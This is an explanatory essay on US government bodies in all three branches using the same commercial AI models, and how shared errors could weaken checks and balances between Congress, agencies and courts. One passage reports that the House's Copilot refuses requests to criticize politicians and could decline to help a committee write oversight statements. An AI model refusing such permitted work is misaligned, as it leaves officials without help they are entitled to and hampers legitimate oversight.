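# Shared AI advisors across the branches of government and their effect on checks and balances

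## What do checks and balances require, and what is a shared AI advisor?

Checks and balances are the powers that let one branch of a government review, block or expose what another branch does. In the national government of the United States, Congress makes the laws, the President and the agencies under the President carry them out, and the courts interpret them when deciding disputes. Each branch has some power over the other two. These powers guard against abuse. They also guard against mistakes, since officials who misread a law may not find out until someone in another branch reads it.

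*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes how officials in all three branches have begun to consult AI systems. They often use the same few commercial products. An AI system is a shared advisor if officials in more than one branch consult it for research, drafting or judgment. A set of closely related systems can also count as one shared advisor. If an agency's lawyer, a committee's staff and a judge's clerk all ask the same system whether an act is lawful, and the system is wrong, their three readings of the law may be worth little more than one.

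### One rule and three readings

Suppose Congress passed a law that allows a labor agency to set safety standards for "workplaces". Years later, with millions of people working from home, the agency adopts a rule that applies those standards to remote employees' kitchens and spare rooms and fines their employers for violations. A home may or may not count as a workplace under the law. If it doesn't, the agency had no authority to make the rule, because an agency has only the powers Congress gives it.

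The agency's own lawyers are the first to face that question. *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Stiff, 2023) explains that for most rules of this kind, the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and normally wait at least thirty days before the final version takes effect. The person who signs the rule has usually been through a check already, because the President nominates the heads of agencies and the Senate can reject them. Federal judges go through the same process.

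The agency must then send the rule to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, before the rule may take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* summarizes the 1996 statute that requires this. A committee can then call the agency's head to a hearing and subpoena documents, though most oversight is informal contact between committee and agency staff.

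The committee cannot cancel the rule. For half a century, Congress wrote "legislative vetoes" into hundreds of statutes, which let one house, or sometimes a single committee, stop an executive action by its own vote. The practice lost its legal basis in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) recounts the case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, an immigration judge had suspended his deportation, and the House of Representatives had reversed the suspension by its own resolution. The Supreme Court held that Congress can make such a change only by passing a law, which requires a vote of both houses and presentation to the President.

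To overturn the home-office rule, both houses must pass a resolution of disapproval and the President must sign it, or two thirds of each house must override a veto. Congress has overturned 43 rules under the 1996 statute, 23 of them in 2025 and 2026. It did so in only four two-year Congresses, each of which opened as the White House changed parties. This suggests that the President who signed was usually undoing a predecessor's rule. Against a sitting President's own agency, the committee's practical tools are publicity and money. Congress can forbid an agency to spend anything on a given activity, as it has done to limit the enforcement of federal marijuana law. A spending ban is a law and needs the President's signature, but either house can hold up the agency's budget by withholding its consent.

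Judges decide only concrete disputes, so the court cannot review the rule until an employer sues. For forty years, a judge who found the word "workplaces" ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was a permissible one. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now use their "independent judgment" on whether an agency has stayed within its authority. They may learn from the agency's reading of the law and give it respect, but they may not defer to it. They still defer on questions of fact and policy. Unlike a committee, a judge who finds that a home is not a workplace can set the rule aside without anyone else's agreement.

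An unlawful rule survives only if the agency's lawyers, Congress and the court all let it through. The branches have different powers and consider the rule at different times, but each has to answer the same central question about what one word means.

### What Madison asked for

The classic account of why checks and balances should work is in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that urged New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Critics had complained that the draft mixed the branches together. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), James Madison agreed that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny", but denied that some overlap amounts to that. Montesquieu, the French authority whom both sides cited, had taken the British constitution as his model, and in Britain the king had a share in legislation and appointed the judges. Madison concluded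 that the separation of powers forbids one branch to hold the *whole* power of another but allows each a partial say in what the others do.

*The Federalist 48* (1788) goes further, arguing that without some overlap the branches could not control one another and the separation would not last. Madison did not trust "parchment barriers", or boundaries that exist only in a constitution's text. He cited Virginia, whose constitution declared the branches separate but left the governor and judges dependent on the legislature for their pay and, in some cases, their continuance in office. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, reported that the legislature had often decided matters that belonged to the courts and was making a habit of directing the executive. Madison's general rule was that no branch should have, "directly or indirectly", an overruling influence over the others. He was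 thinking of salaries, but a branch that wrote the standing instructions for an AI system on which the other two relied would also have an indirect influence over them.

*The Federalist 51* (1788), which scholars generally attribute to Madison though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it, sets out the remedy. Each branch should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing or paying the members of the others. Ideally the people would choose all three through "channels, having no communication whatever with one another". Madison allowed an exception for judges, partly because life tenure soon ends any sense of obligation to whoever appointed them. But he put most weight on giving officials a personal motive, as well as the means, to resist encroachment: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." If members of Congress lose standing when the executive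 takes over their work, they will defend Congress even if they are not especially virtuous.

These three essays do not directly address the possibility of two branches making the same honest mistake. Hamilton came closer in *The Federalist 73* (1788), a defense of the President's veto. He thought the veto's main purpose was to let the President defend the office, and its second was to catch bad laws. The second purpose did not require a President wiser than Congress. Hamilton argued that the more often people examine a measure, and the more their situations differ, the smaller the danger of errors from haste or from "the contagion of some common passion or interest". He thought a bad idea was far less likely to mislead every part of the government at once than to mislead each part in turn. Scholars dispute how much of the constitutional design rests on this reasoning and how much on rivalry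 alone.

### Interest, information and judgment

It helps to separate three things that "independent" can mean when one branch checks another, because each can fail while the other two hold.

Independence of interest is about motives. The committee has it if its members stand to gain, or at least not to lose, by finding fault with the home-office rule. The committee may lack it if the chair belongs to the President's party and wants a favor from the White House. Madison had this kind of independence in mind when he wrote about ambition.

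A branch has independent information when it can find out the facts without relying on the branch it is reviewing. If only the labor agency knows how many people injure themselves at their kitchen tables, the committee has to take the agency's word or force it to open its files. The Supreme Court upheld the power to force disclosure in 1927. In a passage that Garvey and Stiff quote, it reasoned that a legislature cannot legislate well without information and often has to get it from others. The executive branch can, however, claim a privilege for its internal deliberations, and committees and agencies regularly fight over how far that claim reaches.

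Independence of judgment means that one branch's errors do not make the same errors more likely in another. It can fail even when both branches have sound incentives and adequate information. Suppose a hostile committee has every document it asked for, and a judge has life tenure and no stake in the outcome. If the committee's counsel and the judge's clerk have both accepted the same mistaken account of how courts have read the word "workplaces", the rule may get past both the committee and the judge.

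Two careful readers will often agree because they are both right, so agreement alone does not show that their judgment has stopped being independent. Judgment was never completely independent across the branches, since lawyers in all three went to the same law schools and use the same treatises and databases. A shared advisor matters only to the extent that it adds to this existing overlap. It could conceivably reduce some of it, for instance by giving a clerk an argument that no one in the clerk's circle would have made. The *Loper Bright* decision shows that American law treats independent judgment as something a court owes the parties. It forbids judges to leave the legal question to the agency, but it does not address cases where judge and agency each consult the same third party.

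### Four degrees of sharing

A large language model is an AI system that a company trains on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are products built on such models. Training sets the values of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the company can run the same weights for all its customers. To set the model up for a particular job, a customer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each question and that the person asking usually does not see. A Senate committee might instruct the model to write briefings that cite statutes and list objections, while an agency might instruct it to write drafts that support the agency's mission. The customer may also give the model a library of documents to search. The model together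 with its prompt, documents and settings is called a deployment. Two deployments of the same model can answer a question differently. A single deployment can also give different answers when asked the same question twice, because the model usually picks its words partly at random.

"Using the same AI" can therefore mean several things, and they do not carry the same risks.

The closest form of sharing is a single deployment, in which the government buys one assistant and gives logins to the labor agency, the committee and the court. All three then share the model, the system prompt and the document library. Whoever writes the system prompt writes it for all three, including the officials whose job is to act as a check on the writer.

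The branches may instead have separate deployments of one model, with each branch signing its own contract and writing its own prompt. The committee can tell its assistant to look for weaknesses in the agency's legal authority, which the agency is unlikely to do, so the two may get noticeably different memos about the home-office rule. But a prompt may not change what the model learned in training. If the model learned the leading case on "workplaces" incorrectly, it can misstate the case under both prompts, though neither customer caused the error.

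The branches are less closely linked when they use different models from one company, such as an older, cheaper one at the agency and the newest one at the court. The models have different weights, and a particular mistake in the older one may well be gone from the newer one. But the company probably reused much of its training text, many of its methods, and its policies on what a model should decline to do. Using different models also gives little protection against someone altering or withdrawing the service, because one company still supplies them all.

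Finally, the branches may buy from different companies whose models happen to behave alike. Developers who train models on much the same public text with much the same methods could produce the same blind spots, even if the companies have no common owner and no one intended the resemblance. This case is the hardest to notice because the government has three suppliers on paper. Whether they amount to a shared advisor depends on how similar the models' answers are, especially their wrong answers, and that has to be measured.

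Schneier and Sanders draw a line on this scale, but only within the judiciary. They are open to individual judges choosing AI models for their own work, and uneasy about large technology companies running one dominant product that spreads throughout the courts. They argue that AI in a democracy should distribute power rather than concentrate it. Their unease would presumably grow if the agencies whose rules those judges review also used that product.

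### Who gets to ask

The economist Tyler Cowen made an early attempt to think about AI and the branches together in *AGI and the division of powers within government* (2023), a series of questions posted on the blog Marginal Revolution. He imagined an AI that evaluates policies better than human analysts, manages geopolitics better than people can and writes better Supreme Court opinions. He asked who in government would be allowed to consult it. Could any member of the House do so, and would incumbents then have a large advantage over challengers? Could the President call it a kind of weapon and veto other people's access? Would the Federal Reserve's staff get to use it, or only the chair? Cowen also wondered whether such a system would amount to a "fourth branch" of government.

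Nearly all of these questions are about unequal access, which would arise if the service were expensive or restricted by law or for national security. Cowen also mentioned the possibility that everyone could use it, as everyone could then use GPT-4, and remarked that this would raise few questions about *differential* political access. He is right about that, but universal access would also allow an agency, a committee and a court to all take the same bad advice.

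Cowen also asked whether, in the United Kingdom, the party in opposition would have equal access to the AI, and who would count as "the party in opposition". In a parliamentary system, the government is drawn from the legislature and normally commands a majority there, so the legislature as a body is a weaker check on the executive than Congress can be. The courts, opposition parties and public auditors do more of the checking. An advisor that ministers share with their own backbenchers may therefore change little. Sharing it with the opposition's researchers and the national audit office would be closer to the American case, where the advisor is shared between branches that check each other.

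## How far do Congress, the courts and federal agencies already use the same AI?

Officials in all three branches of the US government can now use AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but how much they use them varies. Agencies got cheap access in August 2025, congressional staff adopted chatbots quickly in 2026, and most of the federal judges who answered a recent survey used AI rarely or never. Judges who do use AI favor legal research products, but the models in those products come largely from the same three companies.

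### Executive agencies

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, announced an agreement with Anthropic that offered Claude to all three branches for up to a year, at $1 for each participating body. Other companies made similar "OneGov" agreements. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to executive agencies at the same price that month, Google offered Gemini for less, and Microsoft followed with Copilot in September.

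The Anthropic agreement made Claude available to Congress and the courts "pending their approval", so they were free to refuse it. They had to buy it through their own contracts, while executive agencies could order it from GSA's general schedule. A court that accepted would probably have had its own deployment, with its own system prompt. Even so, a price of $1 could lead all three branches to choose the same product without anyone deciding that they should share one. In March 2026 it was still unclear whether Congress was getting such discounts, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

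In August 2025, GSA also opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try several companies' models. Health and Human Services gave its whole staff ChatGPT in September 2025, and the Defense Department launched its own platform that December with Gemini as the first model. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) studied federal AI contracts and found that spending was rising steeply, with a heavy focus on Defense, but judged the government to be in an experimental phase. Contracts show what agencies buy, but not whether their lawyers use it to interpret statutes.

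Security rules narrow the choice of products. The Interior Department (2026) lets employees put sensitive data only into tools inside an approved "trust boundary", which generally means tools the department has licensed. An employee who wants a second opinion on a confidential draft can't paste it into a chatbot outside that boundary. Claude's place in the executive branch also became uncertain in early 2026, when the administration blacklisted Anthropic and the company sued.

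### Congress

In 2023 the Senate allowed ChatGPT and the forerunners of Gemini and Copilot, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In October 2025 it created a separate tier of approval for tools that may handle official Senate data. A March 2026 memo, reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, approved those three products as the first in that tier. Every Senate employee can use Copilot Chat and also gets a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The memo recommends Copilot for drafting, briefing material, research and analysis. Copilot gets information from Senate files only if a user puts it into a prompt.

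Claude is not on the Senate's list. RedState's *Senate Clears ChatGPT for Staff* (2026) pointed out that Claude's maker was the only one of the four companies then suing the government, but the memo gives no reason for the omission.

The Senate is planning for heavier use of AI. Its Sergeant at Arms, whose office manages the chamber's technology, asked for another $2.8 million for AI licenses after fiscal year 2026. Hemingway (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, also told senators that her office was reviewing more than 40 further tools and wanted to hire a data scientist to develop a language model on the Senate's own premises. Yet in September McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported that Senate offices still had no authorization to use the more advanced tools at the center of the AI safety debate. A Senate committee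 and an agency may therefore be customers of the same company but use models of quite different ability.

The House allows the same three products, plus Claude. It bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in the summer of 2025. The chair of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation told a hearing that 150 members' offices had licenses by December. In January 2026, the House opened the program to every office and committee. About half of the licenses were in use by August 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*.

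House offices also buy AI tools from their own budgets, mostly ChatGPT. CNBC analyzed House spending records for the year to March 31, 2026, and found at least $113,740 in payments to identifiable AI vendors, with $100,580 going to ChatGPT and $13,160 to Claude (Quartz, 2026). At least 71 members' offices, or about one in six, paid for ChatGPT (The Next Web). These sums are small and exclude free accounts and AI bundled with other software, including Copilot, so they can't establish ChatGPT's share of actual use. Spending is growing fast, though. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan*, which tallied House records slightly differently, found $156,693 of AI spending over five quarters, 45% of it in the last one.

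The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members about how they use these tools. Much of the use is ordinary office work, such as press releases, constituents' mail and lists of local reporters. Some is closer to the powers that Congress uses to check agencies. One Republican aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot. The subcommittee he works for has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write lawmakers' questions for them. If a committee's AI overlooked the doubtful reading of "workplaces", lawmakers might not ask about it at a hearing on the home-office rule.

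In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defense bill whose summary began with stray chatbot text, including the words "Claude responded:". When people noticed, Luna wrote that "most staff use it."

Luna's office broke no rule, because House guidance allows staff to draft a bill with AI. It forbids them to give a chatbot sensitive information, make deepfakes, or use AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. Most staff members the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and none could name a colleague whom either chamber had formally disciplined for breaking them. Individual offices can be stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff, for example, must take training, may not use AI for finished speeches, and face unannounced inspections.

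The House's version of Copilot refuses requests to criticize parties, politicians or political groups. This probably spares the House some embarrassment, but it could also hinder oversight if Copilot treated an agency head as a politician and declined to help a committee write a critical statement.

### A check inside Congress

Politico's Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office bills drafted with Claude and ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. One person who had advised the office claimed that its lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would spend writing them from scratch.

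The mistakes are small but can change what a law does. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that AI has trouble telling whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another person described drafts that define "state" as only the 50 states, which can shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal program. Drafts also cite the wrong statutes. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* highlights another complaint from Politico's reporting, that staff who leave the drafting to AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply. If so, they may also be less able to notice when an agency's account of the issue is wrong.

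The office's numbers do not clearly show a surge in requests. Requests rose 72% in the first 60 days of the current Congress compared with the same period of the previous one, but only 5.7% over the first 13 months, from 21,979 to 23,239. Warren Burke, who now heads the office, testified in March 2026 that it was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", so he expected most of the increase to come later. So far, the extra work may come from the time each draft takes rather than the number of drafts. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber.

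Experienced lawyers found these errors by reading the drafts without relying on the tools that produced them. That could change, as the office has asked a group of staff to evaluate Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

The Congressional Research Service, which supplies members with legal and policy analysis, has tested AI on bill summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the summaries had met the service's standards, FedScoop (2026) reported. The service plans to spend twelve months of fiscal 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot, according to Legis1. Other parts of Congress already use four of those five products.

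### The courts

The federal judiciary has left most decisions about AI to individual courts and judges. On July 31, 2025, it issued interim guidance made up mostly of recommendations, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance warns judges not to delegate decisions to AI and to take extreme caution when they use it on novel legal questions. It recommends that they check everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. Courts may approve their own tools, and the guidance encourages them to define the tasks those tools are for.

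The best evidence of how much judges use AI comes from a December 2025 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey went to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. About 62% of them had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The real figures could be higher or lower, since judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more willing to answer, and judges who use it may have been reluctant to admit it. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, selecting a particular AI product in one question but saying in another that they did not use AI in their work.

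Bankruptcy judges used AI most often, with 32% reporting weekly or daily use, but their use matters less for checks on the executive because they seldom rule on whether an agency has exceeded its powers. Among the 43 district judges who replied, about 14% used AI weekly or daily, and nearly half had never used it for work. Least is known about appeals judges and Supreme Court justices, who have the most influence over what agencies may do. Only six appeals judges answered, too few to support any conclusion, and the survey left out the Supreme Court.

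Legal research was the most common use of AI among judges, at 30%. Only 4.5% used AI to inform decisions, and 1.8% to draft documents that they file in cases. But a clerk often does the first research on a case, and about 40% of judges believed that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. Some admitted that they did not know what their staff did. A third of judges permit AI in chambers, a fifth formally forbid it, and about a quarter have no official policy.

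Judges mostly prefer products made for lawyers. About 38% had used the AI research features of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, and 21% had used CoCounsel, the same company's legal assistant. ChatGPT came second, at 29%. Only one of the 112 judges reported using Claude.

### The models inside Westlaw and Lexis

Going by product names alone, the courts look fairly separate from the other branches. The models beneath those names overlap much more.

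Thomson Reuters has contracts with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the models behind CoCounsel and its Deep Research feature, which searches Westlaw, according to Constellation Research's *Thomson Reuters brings agentic AI to legal workflows*. The product uses different models for different tasks. In March 2026 the company tied its flagship assistant, CoCounsel Legal, more closely to Anthropic by rebuilding it with the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for making software that uses Claude to carry out multi-step tasks (Ashraf and Colbert, 2026, *CoCounsel Legal, Reimagined. Fewer Steps. Bigger Outcomes*). The new version can search Westlaw directly.

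A judge's clerk who opens this version may be consulting Claude without having chosen it. If a House committee's lawyer puts the same question to Claude directly, the two branches share an advisor, though neither may realize it. The survey of judges closed about three months before the announcement, so it can't show how many now consult Claude this way.

The clerk and the committee's lawyer might get different answers. CoCounsel can draw on Westlaw's cases and its editors' work, while the lawyer's chatbot may have no such library. Access to real cases helps a tool avoid inventing them, but Jaitley and colleagues note that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a case held, are harder to prevent. That kind of error could mislead both the clerk and the lawyer as they read the home-office rule, even though every case they cite exists.

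Lexis, Westlaw's main competitor, draws on the same suppliers. In August 2025 its legal assistant, Protégé, used several versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, along with a model from the French company Mistral, according to LawSites' *LexisNexis Launches Protégé General AI* (2025). By February 2026 the company was also using models from Google, according to LexisNexis' *General Availability of Lexis+ with Protégé Sets New Standard* (2026). An earlier LexisNexis announcement describes a default setting, "Best Fit", that can choose the model for general tasks. A clerk who leaves that setting on may not know which company's model has answered.

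Thomson Reuters is also moving part of its work to its own model, Thomson. It first used Thomson in a CoCounsel feature that reviews up to 10,000 documents at once, according to the company's *Meet Thomson*. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) quotes the company's technology chief, Joel Hron, as expecting the model to take on "a bigger and bigger share" of CoCounsel's work. That shift would make the courts' tools less like those of Congress and the agencies.

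Thomson Reuters built Thomson on an existing model, however, and two sources differ on which one. Thomson Reuters (2026) names Snowdon, an open-weight model (one whose weights others can download and adapt) from a laboratory that the company founded jointly with Imperial College London. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* names Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both can be true if Snowdon is an adaptation of Qwen. Thomson Reuters has changed the base many times and expects to do so again, so a court would have to keep asking to know which model its research tool runs on.

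### Products, models and branches

Copilot complicates the count in a similar way because Microsoft has built it mainly on OpenAI's models. A Senate aide who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's may be comparing two versions of the same model. The table's figures for courts are the shares of judges who reported any use, however rare, in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues.

| Product | Models beneath it | Executive agencies | Congress | Federal courts |
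|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's GPT | $1 offer from August 2025; all staff at Health and Human Services | Approved in both chambers | 29% |
| Copilot | Mainly OpenAI's GPT | Discount offer from September 2025 | All Senate staff; 6,000 House licenses | 15% |
| Gemini | Google's Gemini | Discount offer from August 2025; Defense Department platform | Approved in both chambers | 15% |
| Claude | Anthropic's Claude | $1 offer from August 2025; in dispute since early 2026 | Approved in the House only | 1% |
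| Westlaw AI research and CoCounsel | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models; Thomson for bulk document review | Extent of use unknown | Extent of use unknown | 38% and 21% |
| Lexis+ AI and Protégé | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral models | Extent of use unknown | Extent of use unknown | 8% |

The two "unknown" rows could be important because lawyers in Congress and the agencies also rely on Westlaw and Lexis, where they may encounter the same AI features as judges do. If so, the branches' most important shared advisor would be a legal database they all already trusted, rather than a chatbot.

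It is also unknown how much of this use involves matters on which one branch must check another. The 30% of judges who do legal research with AI might be asking about agency powers or about filing deadlines. The Post's account of hearing questions and spending amendments shows that Congress uses these tools for some of its oversight, but a few interviews can't establish how much. There is also no figure for how often agency lawyers ask a model whether a planned rule is lawful.

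Neither chamber of Congress publishes its AI policy or a list of approved tools. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks Congress's use of technology, told FedScoop that this makes it difficult to compare the chambers with the executive branch. Finding out whether a committee and the agency it oversees had relied on the same model for the same question would require records from both that show more than the products' names.

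## Do checks depend on independent judgment or only on rival interests?

Suppose records did show that a House committee and the labor agency had asked the same model the same question about the home-office rule. If checks depend only on rivalry, this did little damage to the committee's check, because members of Congress who gain by embarrassing an agency will attack its rule whatever a model told them. If a check also depends on someone reading the law separately and seeing the problem, a shared advisor can disable it without weakening the rivalry, because members can't attack a flaw they haven't noticed.

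The most relevant scholarship appeared between 2006 and 2011, long before officials had chatbots, so its implications for a shared advisor are inferences that the scholars did not draw.

### Rivals who read the same memo

In *The Federalist 51*, Madison wrote that ambition must counteract ambition, assuming that officials would fight for their own branch. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, disputes this widely taught view and argues that politicians compete mainly as members of parties. A senator from the President's party gains little by defending the Senate against the White House and may lose a lot. Congress therefore tends to check a President of the other party and to go along with one of its own. Congress has mostly used the Congressional Review Act to undo the rules of a President who had just left office, which fits this account.

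Even opposing interests may not be enough to make one branch check another. In *The Merits of Faction*, Elinson questions whether Congress has become a tougher check, as would be expected now that divided government is more common and the parties are further apart.

If Levinson and Pildes are right, a shared advisor does the least harm in Congress. When one party controls both the House and the White House, a House committee may not want to find fault with an agency's rule, so little is lost if the model overlooks a flaw. When different parties control them, the chair wants to find a flaw and tells the staff to look for one. The staff will probably ask the model for the strongest arguments against the rule, and it may well supply some good ones, even though it wrote the agency a favorable memo the year before.

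However, people with a motive to look for flaws may still miss them. If the model has misread the leading case on "workplaces", the committee's lawyer may ask for objections and get ten, about cost, privacy and inspectors entering people's homes, but none about the agency's legal authority. The committee would then hold an angry hearing without raising the defect that would have defeated the rule.

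Judges were never meant to be driven by rivalry, and they contribute a separate reading of the statute. On Levinson and Pildes's account, the courts also become a more important check when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Their theory is about interests, but it implies that independent judgment matters most in the courts, where interests play the smallest part. A shared advisor would therefore be most worrying if an agency's lawyer and a judge's clerk both used it while Congress was unwilling to challenge the executive.

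### When voters count on a second opinion

In *Complementary Constraints*, Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010) describe the usual case for separated powers as a case for hiring several agents whose biases are "at least partially uncorrelated". They then work through an example of what voters gain.

A President is deciding whether to attack a hostile country. A successful war is worth 1 unit to the voter, a failed one is worth 0, and staying out is worth 0.5, so the voter wants a war only if its chance of success is above 50%. The President knows that chance, but the voter does not. There is a 25% probability that a pro-war lobby has captured the President, who then gets an extra 0.4 units from going to war. The voter can influence the President only through the next election.

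If the President can act alone, the voter does best by always reelecting after a successful war, never reelecting after a failed one, and reelecting 60% of the time if there was no war. This rule punishes failure more than it rewards success, which partly corrects for the lobby. But a captured President still attacks whenever the chance of success is above 35%, while an honest one attacks only when it is above 55% and so forgoes some wars the voter would have wanted.

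Now suppose that Congress must approve the war, and that the lobby also has a 25% chance of capturing Congress. If the two captures are independent, the lobby captures both only 6.25% of the time. Congress will stop many of the bad wars, so the voter can be less harsh, and a President who stayed out wins reelection about 53% of the time. An honest President now acts at 51.5%, close to what the voter wants, and the voter is better off on average.

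Nzelibe and Stephenson note that their main results hold as long as the captures of the President and Congress are not perfectly correlated. In their example, a captured President acting alone starts a war only if its chance of success is above 35%. With Congress as a check, that threshold drops to about 31.5%, because the voter relies on Congress to refuse. But a captured Congress approves any war with a chance above 30%, so a captured President and a captured Congress would together start a war with a 33% chance of success, which a captured President acting alone would not. The voter would then have been safer with no second branch and a harsher voting rule. Nzelibe and Stephenson point out that double capture is rare, but this is only because they assume that the two captures are independent.

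A shared advisor would weaken the check by misinforming both branches, not by changing their motives as capture does. In the example, the President and Congress both know the war's true chance of success, so neither can make an honest mistake. If both instead relied on the same AI system, and it put the chance at 60% when it was really 40%, an honest President would propose the war and an honest Congress would approve it, since 60% is above both thresholds. Congress's approval would add no protection against the error, even though the lobby had captured neither branch.

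The President may even benefit from sharing an advisor with Congress. In another version of the example, the President can choose whether to ask Congress to approve an attack. If Congress refuses and the President backs down, the voter reelects the President 90% of the time. If the President attacks anyway, success raises the chance of reelection by at most ten percentage points, while failure lowers it by all ninety. With approval, the possible gain and loss are equal. Approval lowers the political risk because voters take it as a sign that someone else examined the plan. If congressional staff examined the plan by consulting the President's own advisor, the President still gets this protection, even though no one examined the plan independently.

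### Better parts and a worse whole

Adrian Vermeule, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, makes the most general version of the argument that branches have to be judged together. In *The System of the Constitution* (2011), he calls a constitutional order "a system of systems". His earlier article *System Effects and the Constitution* (2009) warns against assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. For example, a court of biased judges may still issue unbiased rulings if the judges lean in opposite directions. He adds that when a constitution falls short of the ideal in several ways, its failures can offset one another, so fixing one may make the whole worse.

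A shared advisor could have this effect even if it were better than what each branch used before. Suppose the agency's lawyers and the judge's clerks each make fewer mistakes with the new tool, but the mistakes that remain are now the same ones. An auditor who checked the agency and the court separately would find that the tool had improved the work of both. More unlawful rules might still get through if accuracy didn't rise enough to make up for the overlap, and only measurement can show whether it did.

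The branches also react to one another. Vermeule, reviewing a book by Paul Yowell for the Judicial Power Project, described two opposite ways legislators might respond to the prospect of judicial review. They might check the facts less carefully because they expect judges to catch their mistakes. If judges also relax because they expect legislators to have got the facts right, the two together could reach fewer right answers than either would alone. Or the prospect of review might make legislators more careful, which he calls a sentinel effect.

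A shared advisor could strengthen both reactions. A committee lawyer who has asked the AI and expects a court to look at the rule later has two reasons to stop reading. Agency lawyers who expect the judge's clerk to run the rule through the same tool have a reason to run it first and fix whatever it flags. That would improve the rule, but the remaining flaws would mostly be ones the tool does not detect, so the clerk who ran it again would learn very little.

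These arguments suggest that a check needs independent judgment as well as rivalry, though not for every kind of wrongdoing. If an official has steered a contract to a relative, anyone who sees the documents can tell what is wrong, so the check depends on someone having the motive and power to get them. Deciding whether a kitchen is a "workplace", however, requires interpretation. A shared advisor threatens checks mainly where somebody has to interpret a text, weigh an estimate or notice an omission.

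### What the law already forbids

American law protects independent judgment in a few areas, through rules that courts developed for human helpers and rival officials. None of the decisions discussed here involved an AI system, so applying them to one again requires inference.

The most direct protection is the courts' duty of independent judgment in *Loper Bright*, which the Supreme Court decided six to two. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) traces this duty to section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. Section 706 requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law" (FindLaw). According to CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), that means finding the single best reading of a statute,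 even an ambiguous one.

A judge who consults the same AI as the agency probably does not breach that duty. The judge must not defer to the agency, but a commercial model is not the agency, even if it gave the agency's lawyers the same answer. A judge who adopted the model's reading without forming any view of the statute would be harder to defend, because independent judgment presumably means the judge's own. It would be hard to prove that a judge had done this, since the written opinion could look the same either way. The breach would be clearest if the executive branch had written the instructions for the court's AI assistant, because accepting the assistant's reading could then amount to accepting the agency's.

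Deference could also return by accident. Under *Chevron*, courts upheld many agency readings without deciding that they were the best. A clerk using a model trained on those opinions might get the answer that courts have held a home to be a workplace, when they had held only that the agency was permitted to read the statute that way. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by asking models to summarize *Chevron*-era cases.

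Another line of cases limits how much of a judge's work someone else may do. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather Co.* (1957), a trial judge had sent two antitrust cases to a master, a private lawyer appointed to help the court. The judge cited his crowded calendar and the cases' complexity. The U.S. Supreme Court, with four justices dissenting, accepted neither reason and called the referral "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". The role of masters, it said, is to help judges with particular tasks and "not to displace the court".

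By that standard, a clerk who asks an AI system to find cases is getting help, while a judge who lets it decide what "workplaces" means is close to abdicating. The standard in *La Buy* does not depend on whether the agency uses the same system. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is more relevant because it covers a master's ties to the case. Unless the parties consent, a master generally may not have ties that would disqualify a judge. A government lawyer who had advised the labor agency on the home-office rule could not ordinarily serve as the court's master in the lawsuit over it. But no one is required to check whether the court's AI research assistant runs on the same model that advised the agency.

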